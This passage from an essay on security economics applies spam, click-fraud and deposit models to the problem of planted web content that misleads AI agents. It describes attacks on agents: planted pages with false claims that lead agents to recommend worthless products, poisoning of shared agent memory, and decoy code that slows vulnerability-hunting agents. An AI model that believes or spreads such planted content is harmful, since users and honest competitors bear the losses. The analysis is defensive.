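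These contests may never settle down. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who rewrite their pages whenever it brings them more citations. The rewriting can go on forever if the system retrieves only the few closest documents or gives all the credit to a single document. Some rules for sharing credit guarantee that the rewriting eventually stops, but in simulations such rules sometimes left publishers and users worse off. The model does not include whether documents are true, so it predicts constant rewriting rather than deception. Constant rewriting still affects the cost of checking, because a verdict on a page may no longer hold after the publisher rewrites it.

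### How much protection to buy, and who buys it

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend on protecting information. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers this to S(z, v), and the firm should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents at least a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the one before. The best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, if the risk follows one of two families of curves:

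- S = v ÷ (az + 1)^b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 1
- S = v^(az + 1), with a > 0

Suppose an operator expects to lose $100,000 a year and the risk follows the first curve with b = 1. If the first $25,000 of protection halves the expected loss, the operator should spend exactly $25,000, because another $25,000 would reduce the loss by only about $16,700. If halving the loss cost $100,000, the operator should spend nothing.

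The 37% limit does not hold for every kind of protection. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) reports that the researcher Jan Willemson challenged it. For example, a product that costs $90,000, prevents an entire $100,000 loss and is useless in smaller amounts is worth buying, but it doesn't fit the assumption that the first dollar helps most.

Gordon and Loeb also hold the chance of an attack fixed, so their attackers never respond to the defence. In the inspection game, the benefit of checking jumps once the operator reaches the rate at which attackers give up. An operator that followed the 37% rule could stop just short of that rate and miss the jump. Their finding about very vulnerable information is more useful here. Under the second curve, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because the most exposed information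 costs too much to protect. For subjects with no honest coverage, it may be cheaper for an agent to decline to answer than for the operator to protect it.

Who pays for protection depends on how different defenders' efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes systems that depend on the total effort, the weakest effort or the best effort.

The effectiveness of a shared list of bad websites depends on the total effort put into it. Suppose one large operator loses $1 million a year to planted pages and nine small ones lose $100,000 each. The large operator pays for the list until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. At that point another dollar would still save the ten operators $1.90 in total, but the small ones contribute nothing because each would save only ten cents. Spot checks by different agents can also add up. *Tractable Asymmetric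 Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) gives a formula for the chance that several checkers find an altered passage. The formula was designed for establishing which model had produced a text, but the arithmetic also works for checking facts. If two of a page's 20 claims are false, an agent that checks two at random finds a false one 19% of the time. Five such agents that share their results do so 66% of the time.

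When agents write to a shared memory, its security depends on the least careful agent, because any one of them can let in a false claim that all the others read. If each of 50 agents independently has a 99% chance of keeping the claim out, the chance that all of them do is only about 61%, and it falls further as agents are added. Operators need only one good published refutation, because all of them can reuse it, so the operator with the most to gain relative to its costs writes it and the others wait.

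When a system's reliability depends on total effort, Varian recommends a fine, equal to everyone else's losses, for whoever can prevent failures most cheaply. He recommends a standard of care when reliability depends on the weakest effort, with liability for anyone who falls below it.

Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. The side with lower costs relative to what it has at stake wins. If one 18-cent check cancelled out one planted page in the earlier example, the defender would pay 0.9 cents per dollar at stake. If each page cost $5, the attacker would pay 83 cents per dollar at stake and give up. If each page cost one cent, the attacker would pay less than 0.2 cents per dollar and keep going, and the defender would have to spend as much as it could. The attacker has the advantage when a page costs less than 5.4 cents.

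### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders have the advantage when the attacker has to do the checking. An AI agent that searches software for security flaws forms many suspicions and tests some of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* that testing a suspicion costs such an agent 11.1 times as much as forming one. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions, started testing 24 of them and abandoned 63% of those tests.

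The researchers exploited this by adding decoys, pieces of code that resemble real flaws but that no input can activate. The defender has secret information that makes it easy to confirm that a decoy is harmless. An attacker without that information has to solve a very hard mathematical problem to do so.

Researchers tested five models on 70 versions of open-source programs, with five decoys in each and a three-hour limit per run. The decoys reduced the number of real flaws that the agents found by 38.7% to 60.4%. When the researchers warned one model about possible decoys, the reduction was still 37.2%. The warning also lowered the number of flaws that model found in programs without decoys, so a defender might gain something just by announcing decoys.

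The agents spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output on decoys. An attacker would therefore need a budget about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large to do the same useful work, a significant but not prohibitive increase. After 30 hours of preparation for the whole set, adding the decoys took 69 minutes per program and made the code 13.8% longer. The decoys would presumably also waste the time of honest researchers who use agents to find and report flaws. They do nothing against a seller who plants product pages, because that seller is not searching for anything.

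## Who bears the losses, and why intermediaries may tolerate them

An operator tolerates more planted content when other people bear most of the losses. The operator's share of the losses depends on who else the content harms and how the operator earns its money.

### Who loses from one bad recommendation

Suppose an agent recommends the worthless password manager from the earlier example and the user buys it for $30. The user later spends two hours finding a replacement and changing passwords. At $25 an hour, that time brings the user's loss to $80. An honest competitor that would have made the sale loses perhaps $20 in profit. Together they lose about $100, while the seller takes in $30.

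Some losses are harder to price. The planted pages might invent a quotation from a real security expert who has never heard of the product, or carry the name of a magazine that never reviewed it. The expert may not find out for months, because agents repeat the quotation only to users who ask about password managers.

| Who is harmed | Loss | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Money, time, perhaps private data | Check before paying, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent |
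| Honest competitor | Sales | Publish accurate pages, but not remove false ones |
| Person falsely described | Reputation | Ask for a correction after finding out |
| Publisher whose name the attacker borrows | Readers' trust | Warn readers after finding out |
| Operator | Complaints, refunds, lost customers | Choose sources, check pages, ask the user before a payment |
| Model provider | Reputation, lost customers | Train the model to resist, filter search results |

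The operator and the model provider, often the same company, can prevent far more losses than the other parties, who mostly bear them, because they handle millions of tasks and can reuse a check across all of them. Sites that sell space to attackers could also refuse planted articles, but they earn a fee from each one and lose little when a distant buyer gets a bad product.

Honest competitors can also lose customers when a defence is so strict that an agent denies their genuine products exist.

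### How spam came to cost 100 times what it earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated losses of this kind from email spam at almost $20 billion a year for American firms and consumers. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, which gives an externality ratio of about 100, or $100 of losses for every dollar of revenue.

Most of the cost is the time people spend deleting spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a critic of the estimate, reconstructs the calculation. Of 90 billion spam emails a day, about 1.2% got past the filters. If each took five seconds to delete and people's time was worth $25 an hour, the annual cost was $13.7 billion. Businesses' spending on anti-spam technology added about $6.5 billion. The revenue estimate relies on computer scientists who infiltrated spam operations, as Kanich and colleagues did with Storm.

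Several of these numbers are educated guesses. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, asked some people how long they took to delete a spam email and got an answer closer to one second. He also gives the spammers' income as around $300 million. The ratio changes a good deal with these two numbers:

| Time to delete one email | Spammers take in $200 million | Spammers take in $300 million |
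|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 101 | 67 |
| 1 second | 46 | 31 |

Even 31 is a very high ratio. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao put spam's ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution, so a ratio of 31 would make spam about as wasteful as car theft.

The published ratio also compares costs in America alone with worldwide revenue. The earlier version divides the losses by spammers' profit, while the published one divides them by revenue, yet both ratios are about 100. I would trust little beyond the order of magnitude.

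Most of spam's cost fell on people who never bought anything. In the password manager sale, the ratio of others' losses to the attacker's revenue is only 3.3, because it covers one buyer and one competitor and leaves out what operators spend on checking honest pages. The inspection game includes that spending. With one-cent items and a $6 penalty, the operator loses about $20 per 100 pages while the attacker takes in about $3, a ratio of 6.7. Measured against the attacker's profit, the ratio would be infinite, because attackers only break even in that equilibrium.

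Rao and Reiley also estimated that if nobody paid for filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They warn against taking the figure literally, because most people would give up on email first. If planted content became that common, people would probably stop letting agents read the open web, and honest small publishers would lose those readers too.

### Guardians who do not suffer the failure

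*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. Its main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

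Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that the spending figures puzzled him until Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reports that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, and a great deal of fraud followed.

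The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways too. Still, it is some evidence that a company with a large security budget may not be protecting its customers. A bank that dismisses complaints never learns which frauds are happening, so it can spend a lot on the wrong protection. Something similar may explain why developers have trained models better against planted commands than against false claims. A command that leaks private data embarrasses the developer, but a user who buys a mediocre wristband because of a false claim may never complain. False claims are also harder to detect, so incentives are at most part of the explanation.

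People also spend too little on security when the harm falls on strangers. Anderson reports Varian's observation that computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but hardly $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed that the networks where such attacks originate should bear the cost, because they can press their customers to install protection. An operator whose agents publish summaries for other agents has a similarly weak incentive to prevent false ones, because most of the harm falls on other operators' users.

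Customers could reward a careful company by paying it more, but only if they can recognise it. Anderson and Moore apply George Akerlof's theory of the used car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose users would pay $20 a month for an agent that resists planted content and $12 for one that doesn't, and that the two cost $17 and $10 to run. If half the agents on sale are of each kind, users who can't tell them apart will pay $16 for either. The careful operator then loses $1 a month on every user, while the careless one makes $6. Once the careful operators have left, the price falls to $12, even though users would have paid enough to cover the cost of the better agent.

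Competition can make this worse for a while. Anderson and Moore note that customers reward software companies for new features and for being first, so a company trying to win a market has good reason to leave security for later.

### Click fraud and the search engine's revenue

A search engine that sells advertising has a more direct conflict of interest, because it gets paid for fraudulent clicks it fails to detect. Click fraud is clicking on an advertisement with no interest in the product. Some websites that carry advertisements do it to increase their income, and some advertisers do it to use up a competitor's budget. Wilbur and Zhu (2009) asked in *Click Fraud* whether the search engine gains from stopping this fraud.

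In the basic model, two companies bid for one advertising slot. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid for each click. If the winner uses up the budget it set, the other company gets the slot for free.

Suppose the slot brings 100 real customers and is worth $600 to the weaker bidder for the whole period. Without fraud, that company bids $6 a click and the search engine earns $600. If everyone expects another 25 fraudulent clicks, 20% of the 125 clicks are fraudulent, so both companies lower their bids by 20%. The winner pays $4.80 for each of the 125 clicks, which again comes to $600. In general, if everybody knows that x% of clicks are fraudulent, bids fall by x% and neither the advertisers nor the search engine loses money.

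Real advertisers don't know how many clicks will be fraudulent. Suppose there is a 75% chance of no fraudulent clicks and a 25% chance of 100, so the average is still 25. The outcome now depends on how closely matched the bidders are.

| Case | Price per click | Search engine's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $6.00 | $600 |
| 25 fraudulent clicks, known in advance | $4.80 | $600 |
| 0 or 100 fraudulent clicks, slot worth $600 to both bidders | $4.50 | $450 |
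| 0 or 100 fraudulent clicks, slot worth $2,000 to one and $600 to the other | $5.25 | $656 |

When the bidders are equal, the winner protects itself by setting a budget for only 100 clicks. If the fraudulent clicks arrive, the budget runs out halfway and the loser gets the remaining customers for nothing. This makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive, so both companies bid less.

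By contrast, a company that values the slot at $2,000 keeps paying even if half the clicks are fraudulent, because another 100 clicks still bring it customers worth $1,000. Its competitor can no longer hope for a free slot, so it bids $5.25, the price at which it would break even if it won with a budget for 100 clicks. The stronger company pays that price for an average of 125 clicks, and the search engine earns $56 more than it would without fraud.

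A search engine therefore has a strong reason to fight fraud where many similar companies compete, such as for the word "hotel", and less reason where one company values the slot far more than anyone else, as with its own brand name. But extra revenue of $56 could still leave the search engine worse off, because it passes some of the money on to websites, including those that commit the fraud.

How the search engine pays those websites also matters. A fixed fee per click gives a website's owner no reason to care whether fraud drives down bids. A share of the advertising revenue gives the owner some reason, but not much if thousands of websites carry the same advertisements and each has little effect on the price. Wilbur and Zhu suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each website, so that a site's own price would fall if many of its clicks were fraudulent.

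### Google's reply and the case for a neutral auditor

The debate had started in 2006, when Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that click fraud had a "perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen", because advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less. His reasoning matches Wilbur and Zhu's result for fraud that everyone expects, but their other results show where it fails.

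Google replied that critics had taken the remark out of context. Ghosemajumder (2006), who worked on the problem at Google, points out in *"Let click fraud happen"?* that Schmidt was answering a hypothetical question and went on to call click fraud a bad thing that Google tries to detect and eliminate. Ghosemajumder adds that the company tries to catch every invalid click before billing the advertiser.

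Google had a good reason to try to stop click fraud. Schneier (2006), in *Google's Click-Fraud Crackdown*, wrote that it put the company's whole advertising business, then worth $6 billion a year, at risk because advertisers could not be sure that anyone was looking at their advertisements. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, modelled publishers, advertising networks and advertisers, and concluded that networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Google lists the paper among its own research, which is a reason for some caution. The paper's model is compatible with one in which a network gains from neglecting fraud in some auctions, provided the network still gains from fighting fraud overall.

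Outsiders could not easily tell how hard Google was trying to stop click fraud. The Click Fraud Network, a group of advertisers, agencies and search providers, estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 may have been fraudulent. *Google Claims Click Fraud a "Fraction of One Percent"* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2006) reports that Google's own figure was below 1%. The figures probably measure different things, since Google's counted fraud found after it had billed the advertiser. Bryant reported in eWeek that Google accused outside firms of using small samples and exaggerating the problem. But Google would not publish its own methods, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

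Wilbur and Zhu therefore propose a neutral auditor that could examine a search engine's filters in confidence, much as Nielsen measures television audiences for broadcasters and advertisers. They doubt that competition would solve the problem. A search engine cannot prove to advertisers that it is doing its best, and advertisers buy from every search engine anyway because each reaches different customers.

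Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, had already carried out something like an audit of Google's methods. He concluded in an independent report that its efforts against click fraud were reasonable, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Click Fraud Efforts Are "Reasonable"* (2006). Google also paid $90 million in July 2006 to settle a lawsuit by advertisers over click fraud. One favourable report is weak evidence about later years, when both the filters and the fraud had changed.

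### Why removing bad publishers can backfire

*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models an advertising network that chooses both how strict its fraud detection is and how much it pays the websites that carry its advertisements. In the model, a network worried about fraud may sometimes need to pay websites more, even though lower payments make fraud less rewarding.

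A stricter fraud filter also rejects some honest clicks, so a network that adopts one may need to pay sites more per click. Suppose a website earns ten cents a click and the new filter wrongly rejects 10% of honest clicks. An honest site now averages nine cents per click and may move to another network. Paying 11.1 cents per accepted click restores its income. If the filter catches 60% of the clicks on a wholly fraudulent site, that site averages only 4.4 cents per click even at the higher rate, less than half what the honest site earns.

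Removing dishonest sites can increase fraud. In *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (George Mason University, 2026), Min Chen explains that a network with fewer bad sites may no longer see a need for strict detection, which encourages the remaining ones to commit much more fraud. For example, 100 sites that each produce 100 fraudulent clicks produce 10,000 in total. If the network removes 60 of them and relaxes its filter, and the other 40 each triple their output, the total rises to 12,000. An operator in the inspection game does much the same as this network when it cuts its checks after months of finding nothing.

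The university's article puts ad fraud at more than 20% of global spending on online advertising, and forecasts more than $678 billion of such spending in 2025. Fraud would then exceed $135 billion a year, although estimates of hidden fraud are as open to dispute now as they were in 2006. Chen advises advertisers to check results with outside tools rather than rely on the networks' own reports.

The same trade-off applies to an AI provider that filters the pages its agents read. A stricter filter drives away some honest publishers unless they get something in return, such as more visitors or a share of revenue. But the provider has no contract with most publishers, so it has no existing payment that it could increase to compensate them.

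### How AI providers earn their money

Click fraud is profitable for a search engine only when it adds something the search engine can charge for. Planted content rarely gives an AI provider that sells subscriptions anything extra to charge for. If users learned that a fifth of an agent's recommendations were bad, they might pay a fifth less for it, and the provider would have no extra click revenue to make up the difference.

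Subscribers often don't notice a bad purchase. Suppose a subscriber pays $240 a year, notices one bad purchase in five and cancels after one in ten of those. The provider then loses $4.80 on average from a bad purchase that costs the user and the honest competitor $100 in total. If a check costs 18 cents and catches 90% of bad purchases, checking saves the provider money only when more than 4.2% of purchases are bad. If the provider had to bear the whole $100, that threshold would fall to 0.2%.

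Free users give the provider even less reason to check. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch, while the service had more than a billion weekly users. At under $1 per user per year, and assuming the same chances that a user notices and leaves, one bad purchase costs the provider less than two cents. An 18-cent check would therefore cost more than it saved even if every page were bad. The average is misleadingly low, because OpenAI does not show advertisements to everyone and the business is growing. But even at $20 per user per year, checking would save the provider money only if more than half the pages were bad. Free users benefit when a provider trains a model to resist planted content for its paying customers, but they are more likely to miss out on protection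 that costs money for every page.

Advertising gives OpenAI mixed motives. A seller who gets into ChatGPT's answers by planting pages does not need to buy an advertisement, so OpenAI loses a potential customer and has a reason to stop the practice. But honest companies that lose their place in the answers may buy advertisements to get it back.

A dishonest seller can also buy an advertisement. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views of a ChatGPT advertisement fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, the password manager seller could appear in 1,000 conversations for about a fifth of the $120 that the three planted pages cost. Fewer users would probably buy, since they can see that it is an advertisement. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that 4.44% of companies advertising on a search engine were bad,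 compared with 2.73% of those at the top of its ordinary results. Only the advertisers paid the search engine.

Wilbur and Zhu's analysis applies most directly to clicks on these advertisements. Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) reports that advertisers pay for most of them by the click or by results, and that they usually appear after ChatGPT's answer. Advertisers seem to be watching the results closely. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions advertising agencies that complained of poor performance a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The complaints and the falling price may only mean that a new kind of advertisement works less well than its first buyers hoped, so they are not evidence of click fraud. If OpenAI runs the advertisements only in its own app, outside websites cannot inflate their income by clicking on them, and the main worry would be competitors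 trying to exhaust one another's budgets.

Commissions may be less dangerous than they look. An AI provider that takes 10% of each sale earns $3 when its agent buys the worthless password manager, but it would also have earned $3 from an honest product at the same price. It gains only if the planted pages lead to an extra sale or a more expensive one. If the provider has to return the commission after a refund, it does better with the honest product.

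The closest parallel to click fraud is selling model use by the token, as OpenAI does to businesses. If fake papers waste 35.9% of an agent's steps, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, and every step costs the same, the operator must buy about 56% more tokens for the same useful work. The model provider earns more from the wasted steps, just as a search engine earns from undetected fraudulent clicks. An operator that compares its bills across providers may notice and switch, which is easier for a company with a large bill than for a person with one subscription.

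Reputation and competition are likely to restrain AI providers more than they restrained search engines, because outsiders can test an AI system without seeing how its defences work. Chen, Ren and colleagues compared 13 models this way, whereas advertisers could not run a similar test on Google's click filter. Published scores from such tests help customers recognise a careful provider and pay it more. But the scores cover only the attacks that researchers have thought of, and a provider can train its models to do well on a known test.

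Large providers may also benefit from a moderate amount of planted content. Gans observes that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google gained from spam, because good filters benefit from scale and small email companies could not keep up. A large AI provider can spread the cost of checking a page over far more users than a small one. It has a strong reason to protect its own users well enough to keep them, but much less reason to share its list of bad pages with smaller competitors or to help drive the attackers out of business.

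## Making publication cost something: fees, deposits, puzzles and quotas

In the inspection game, a small cost or penalty per item can deter attackers who otherwise publish almost for free. A platform could impose one by charging a fee, holding a deposit, making publishers spend computer time or limiting how much each account may publish. Opponents of email spam debated most of these ideas twenty years ago. The main problem was that a charge high enough to stop spammers also hurt honest senders.

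### Puzzles that use up computer time

Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* proposed in 1992 that senders be required to do a moderately hard computation for each email. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* gives the example of a ten-second puzzle for each email to a stranger. A person would hardly notice the delay, but one computer could send at most 8,640 such emails a day.

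The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the computation. The sender hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the arbitrary number until the result starts with enough zeros. Getting 20 binary zeros takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient can check the answer by computing one hash. Including the address and the time stops the sender from reusing an answer.

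Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine cost about $1 a day to own and run, and a spammer might want to earn another $1 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email, so a machine would need to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To hold it to that number, each puzzle must take about 43 seconds (the 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000).

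The second calculation is for spammers who use hijacked machines. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so keeping spam to 1% of that would allow 250 million spam emails a day. Divided among a million hijacked machines, that is 250 each. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle for each email must take 86,400 ÷ 250 = 346 seconds.

Computers that weren't sending spam sent an average of about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some sent far more. Laurie and Clayton studied about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that requiring a 346-second puzzle for each email would stop 1.56% of them from sending their usual daily mail. Many people also turn on a computer shortly before they write, so they can't spread the puzzles over 24 hours as a spammer can. When measured by the hour instead of the day, the puzzle would hinder 13% of senders.

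The first calculation was probably too pessimistic. It relied on press reports that about 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, but Kanich and colleagues later measured a rate hundreds of times lower. They found revenue of $7.86 per million emails, so a puzzle that took a third of a second to solve would have made spam from bought machines unprofitable. Spam from hijacked machines is harder to deter because the machines' owners pay for the computing. The puzzle limits how much each machine can send but adds almost nothing to the spammer's costs.

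Most replies tried to spare honest senders the work. Adam Back used Hashcash to rescue legitimate mail from spam filters instead of requiring it for every email. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen suggested puzzles only for mail that a filter already suspects. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that requiring proof of work only for a first contact might change the result, but said such schemes bring many complications.

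Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), made the difficulty of the puzzle depend on the sender's reputation. New senders get a hard puzzle, which becomes easy after several legitimate emails and hard again as soon as a filter detects spam. This is hard on newcomers, but according to one security company, more than 95% of the email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. In a simulation where the filter was right 99% of the time, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, while honest senders spent 52.

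John Levine, a writer on email policy, objected on CircleID that spammers would adapt. They had many hijacked machines in reserve and could look up which ones had good reputations, as they already did to avoid blacklists. According to Levine, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines made the puzzles unusable.

Puzzles are even less suited to deterring planted pages than spam email, because a page can earn far more than an email. If a processor core rents for four cents an hour, a 346-second puzzle costs about 0.4 cents. A puzzle would have to run for 125 hours to cost an attacker $5, and honest publishers would have to pay the same.

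### Deposits that the reader may keep

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed an "attention bond". The recipient sets an amount that any stranger must deposit before an email gets through. After reading the email, the recipient returns the deposit or keeps it. The sender's expected cost is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it, so the cost is small for someone who sends welcome mail.

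The same idea would work for web pages if a platform held the deposits and kept those of publishers it caught cheating. Suppose a planted page costs one cent and earns $6 if it gets through. The platform checks one page in ten, catches 90% of the planted pages it checks and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It holds each deposit for a month, which costs the publisher interest at 10% a year.

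| | Flat fee of $5.45 | Deposit of $61 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average profit per page | $0 | –$0.55 |
| Honest publisher's average cost per page | $5.45 | $0.81 |

Both charges stop the attacker, but an honest page that earns its publisher $2 is worth publishing only under the deposit. Most of the deposit's 81-cent cost is interest, so returning deposits sooner would lower that cost further.

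A deposit's advantage over a fee depends on how accurate the checks are. In this example, a planted page is 18 times as likely as an honest one to lose its deposit. If checks caught 60% of planted pages and wrongly rejected 30% of honest ones, it would be only twice as likely, and the deposit would work much more like a fee. An email recipient makes this judgement just by reading the message. But an agent that has believed a false page will return the deposit, so somebody else has to do the checking.

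Deposits can do better than a perfect spam filter, according to Loder and colleagues, because they can compensate the reader. A filter would block a message that earns the sender $1 but wastes 20 cents of the reader's time. With a deposit, the sender could pay the reader 30 cents for that time, and both would gain.

But a reader who profits from deposits may set them too high. Suppose strangers' messages cost the reader 20 cents each on average, senders' gains are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the reader always keeps the deposit. In Loder and colleagues' model, a 20-cent deposit is best for senders and the reader together, while a 60-cent deposit is best for the reader alone and halves the number of messages. A platform that kept forfeited deposits would be similarly tempted to reject honest pages.

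Email providers did not widely adopt deposits, and Levine gives several reasons in *Attention Bonds* (2008). Criminals could issue fake deposits, or trick people into writing to them and keep the money. A $2 deposit was a large part of a week's spare income for someone in a Ghanaian internet café, who might not have a bank account. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that deposits on only one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many. The scheme also needed a reliable way to identify senders, which would let email providers judge them by reputation without moving any money. Lim added in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) that hijacked computers might defeat deposits.

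Flat fees were easier to run. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. Van Alstyne told BU Today that this would reduce fraudulent email but probably increase unsolicited advertising. A fee on planted content could likewise deter fraudsters but not established companies.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

Recent floods of AI-written submissions show how such measures work for people who have to read everything they receive. From April 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations, paid people who reported security flaws, with about $500 for a minor one. Language models let anyone produce a convincing report in minutes, but three or four maintainers then each had to spend between half an hour and three hours on it.

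| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Sixteen hours in January 2026 | 7 | None |
| Spring 2026, without rewards | More than one a day | 15–16% |

Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, considered charging reporters a submission fee, refundable if their report was sound. He rejected the idea in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* because international payments and disputes would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings. Bans did little, since a banned user could open a new account the following week. The project instead ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, according to ITPro.

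Reports fell sharply at first, but the project had also moved to a different reporting platform. In March it returned to the old platform, still without rewards. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that reports soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate. This time most were detailed and serious. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises his account of the change and reports that the confirmation rate recovered.

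Removing the rewards did not keep the number of reports down for long. Its effect on their quality is less clear, because the reports improved while AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws. Money was not the whole cause of the bad reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails had kept paying rewards without a similar flood.

The maintainers then tried rationing. In July they accepted reports only from customers with a paid support contract, according to LWN.net. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But by October about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project made reports of minor and medium flaws public so that outsiders could help assess them, and limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. In November, *curl on OSS-Scanner*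 (Stenberg, 2026) reported that curl had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and that the service had sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email.

A deposit would not have solved this later problem. If the project returned deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, a typical reporter would lose the money about 85% of the time, although many of the other reports describe real bugs. If it returned them for every honest report, the deposit would hardly reduce the number of reports. Deposits can discourage dishonest reports, but maintainers also need time to read accurate ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each issue takes hours to days and better reports take longer.

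### Caps on people who are numerous

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. It announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. This 4.4% increase was slightly faster than the average of about 3% a month over the previous two years, when submissions doubled.

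A cap like this affects only the most prolific submitters. Suppose 950 people submit one paper a month and 50 submit four, for a total of 1,150. A cap of two lowers the total to 1,050, but if the number of people then grows by a tenth, the total rises to 1,155. If the cap counts only the person who uploads the paper, co-authors can also take turns, and a team of five can post ten papers a month. One month of figures cannot show how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap.

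STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. The public list still showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. If papers have three authors on average, about 1,000 people at the limit could have written them all, and a field with 3,000 active authors could submit 5,000.

The organisers had other aims as well. They publish submissions under the authors' names and require a video in which an author explains the work, so that a paper nobody understands may embarrass the people who signed it. These rules did not keep the number of submissions down, but that number is little evidence of whether they improved the papers.

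Neither flood needed fake identities. Tens of thousands of real researchers can stay within a generous personal limit and still overwhelm the people who read their work. Laurie and Clayton found a similar problem with email, where a limit high enough for busy honest senders also let a million hijacked machines send a lot of spam.

Attackers can also buy more identities. A quota then adds this much to the cost of each item:

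added cost per item = cost of a new identity ÷ items it can publish before a quota or ban stops it

If an account costs $2 and can post two reviews a month for a year, the quota adds about eight cents per review. If the platform detects and bans the account after its first review, the added cost is $2. The quota therefore helps mainly by giving the platform time to catch an account before it posts much. Loder and colleagues cite research by Friedman and Resnick showing that where new identities are cheap, newcomers have to "pay their dues", for example by accepting lower limits until they have earned trust.

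### Pages, reviews and tools

No one can charge for all publishing on the open web. Domain sellers collect a yearly fee, but a single $10 domain could host all 143 articles in the estimated wristband campaign for about seven cents each. Sites that sell space charge more, but they profit from planted articles. A search engine or AI provider is better placed to demand a deposit, because it can leave a page out of the results agents see.

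The deposit would have to be set according to what a page could earn. In the password manager example, three planted pages bring in $7,440, so each earns $2,480 and costs $40 to make and place. If the provider checks one page in ten, it needs a deposit of about $24,600 per page, which would exclude almost everyone. If it checks every page, about $230 is enough. Even then, if 5% of honest pages are wrongly rejected, an honest publisher would lose an average of $11.50 a page. A company selling software might accept that, but a hobbyist who reviews software for free would not. Requiring deposits across the whole web would therefore remove many of the independent sources that agents need. Deposits make more sense for a limited class of pages, such as offers that an agent may buy from without asking the user.

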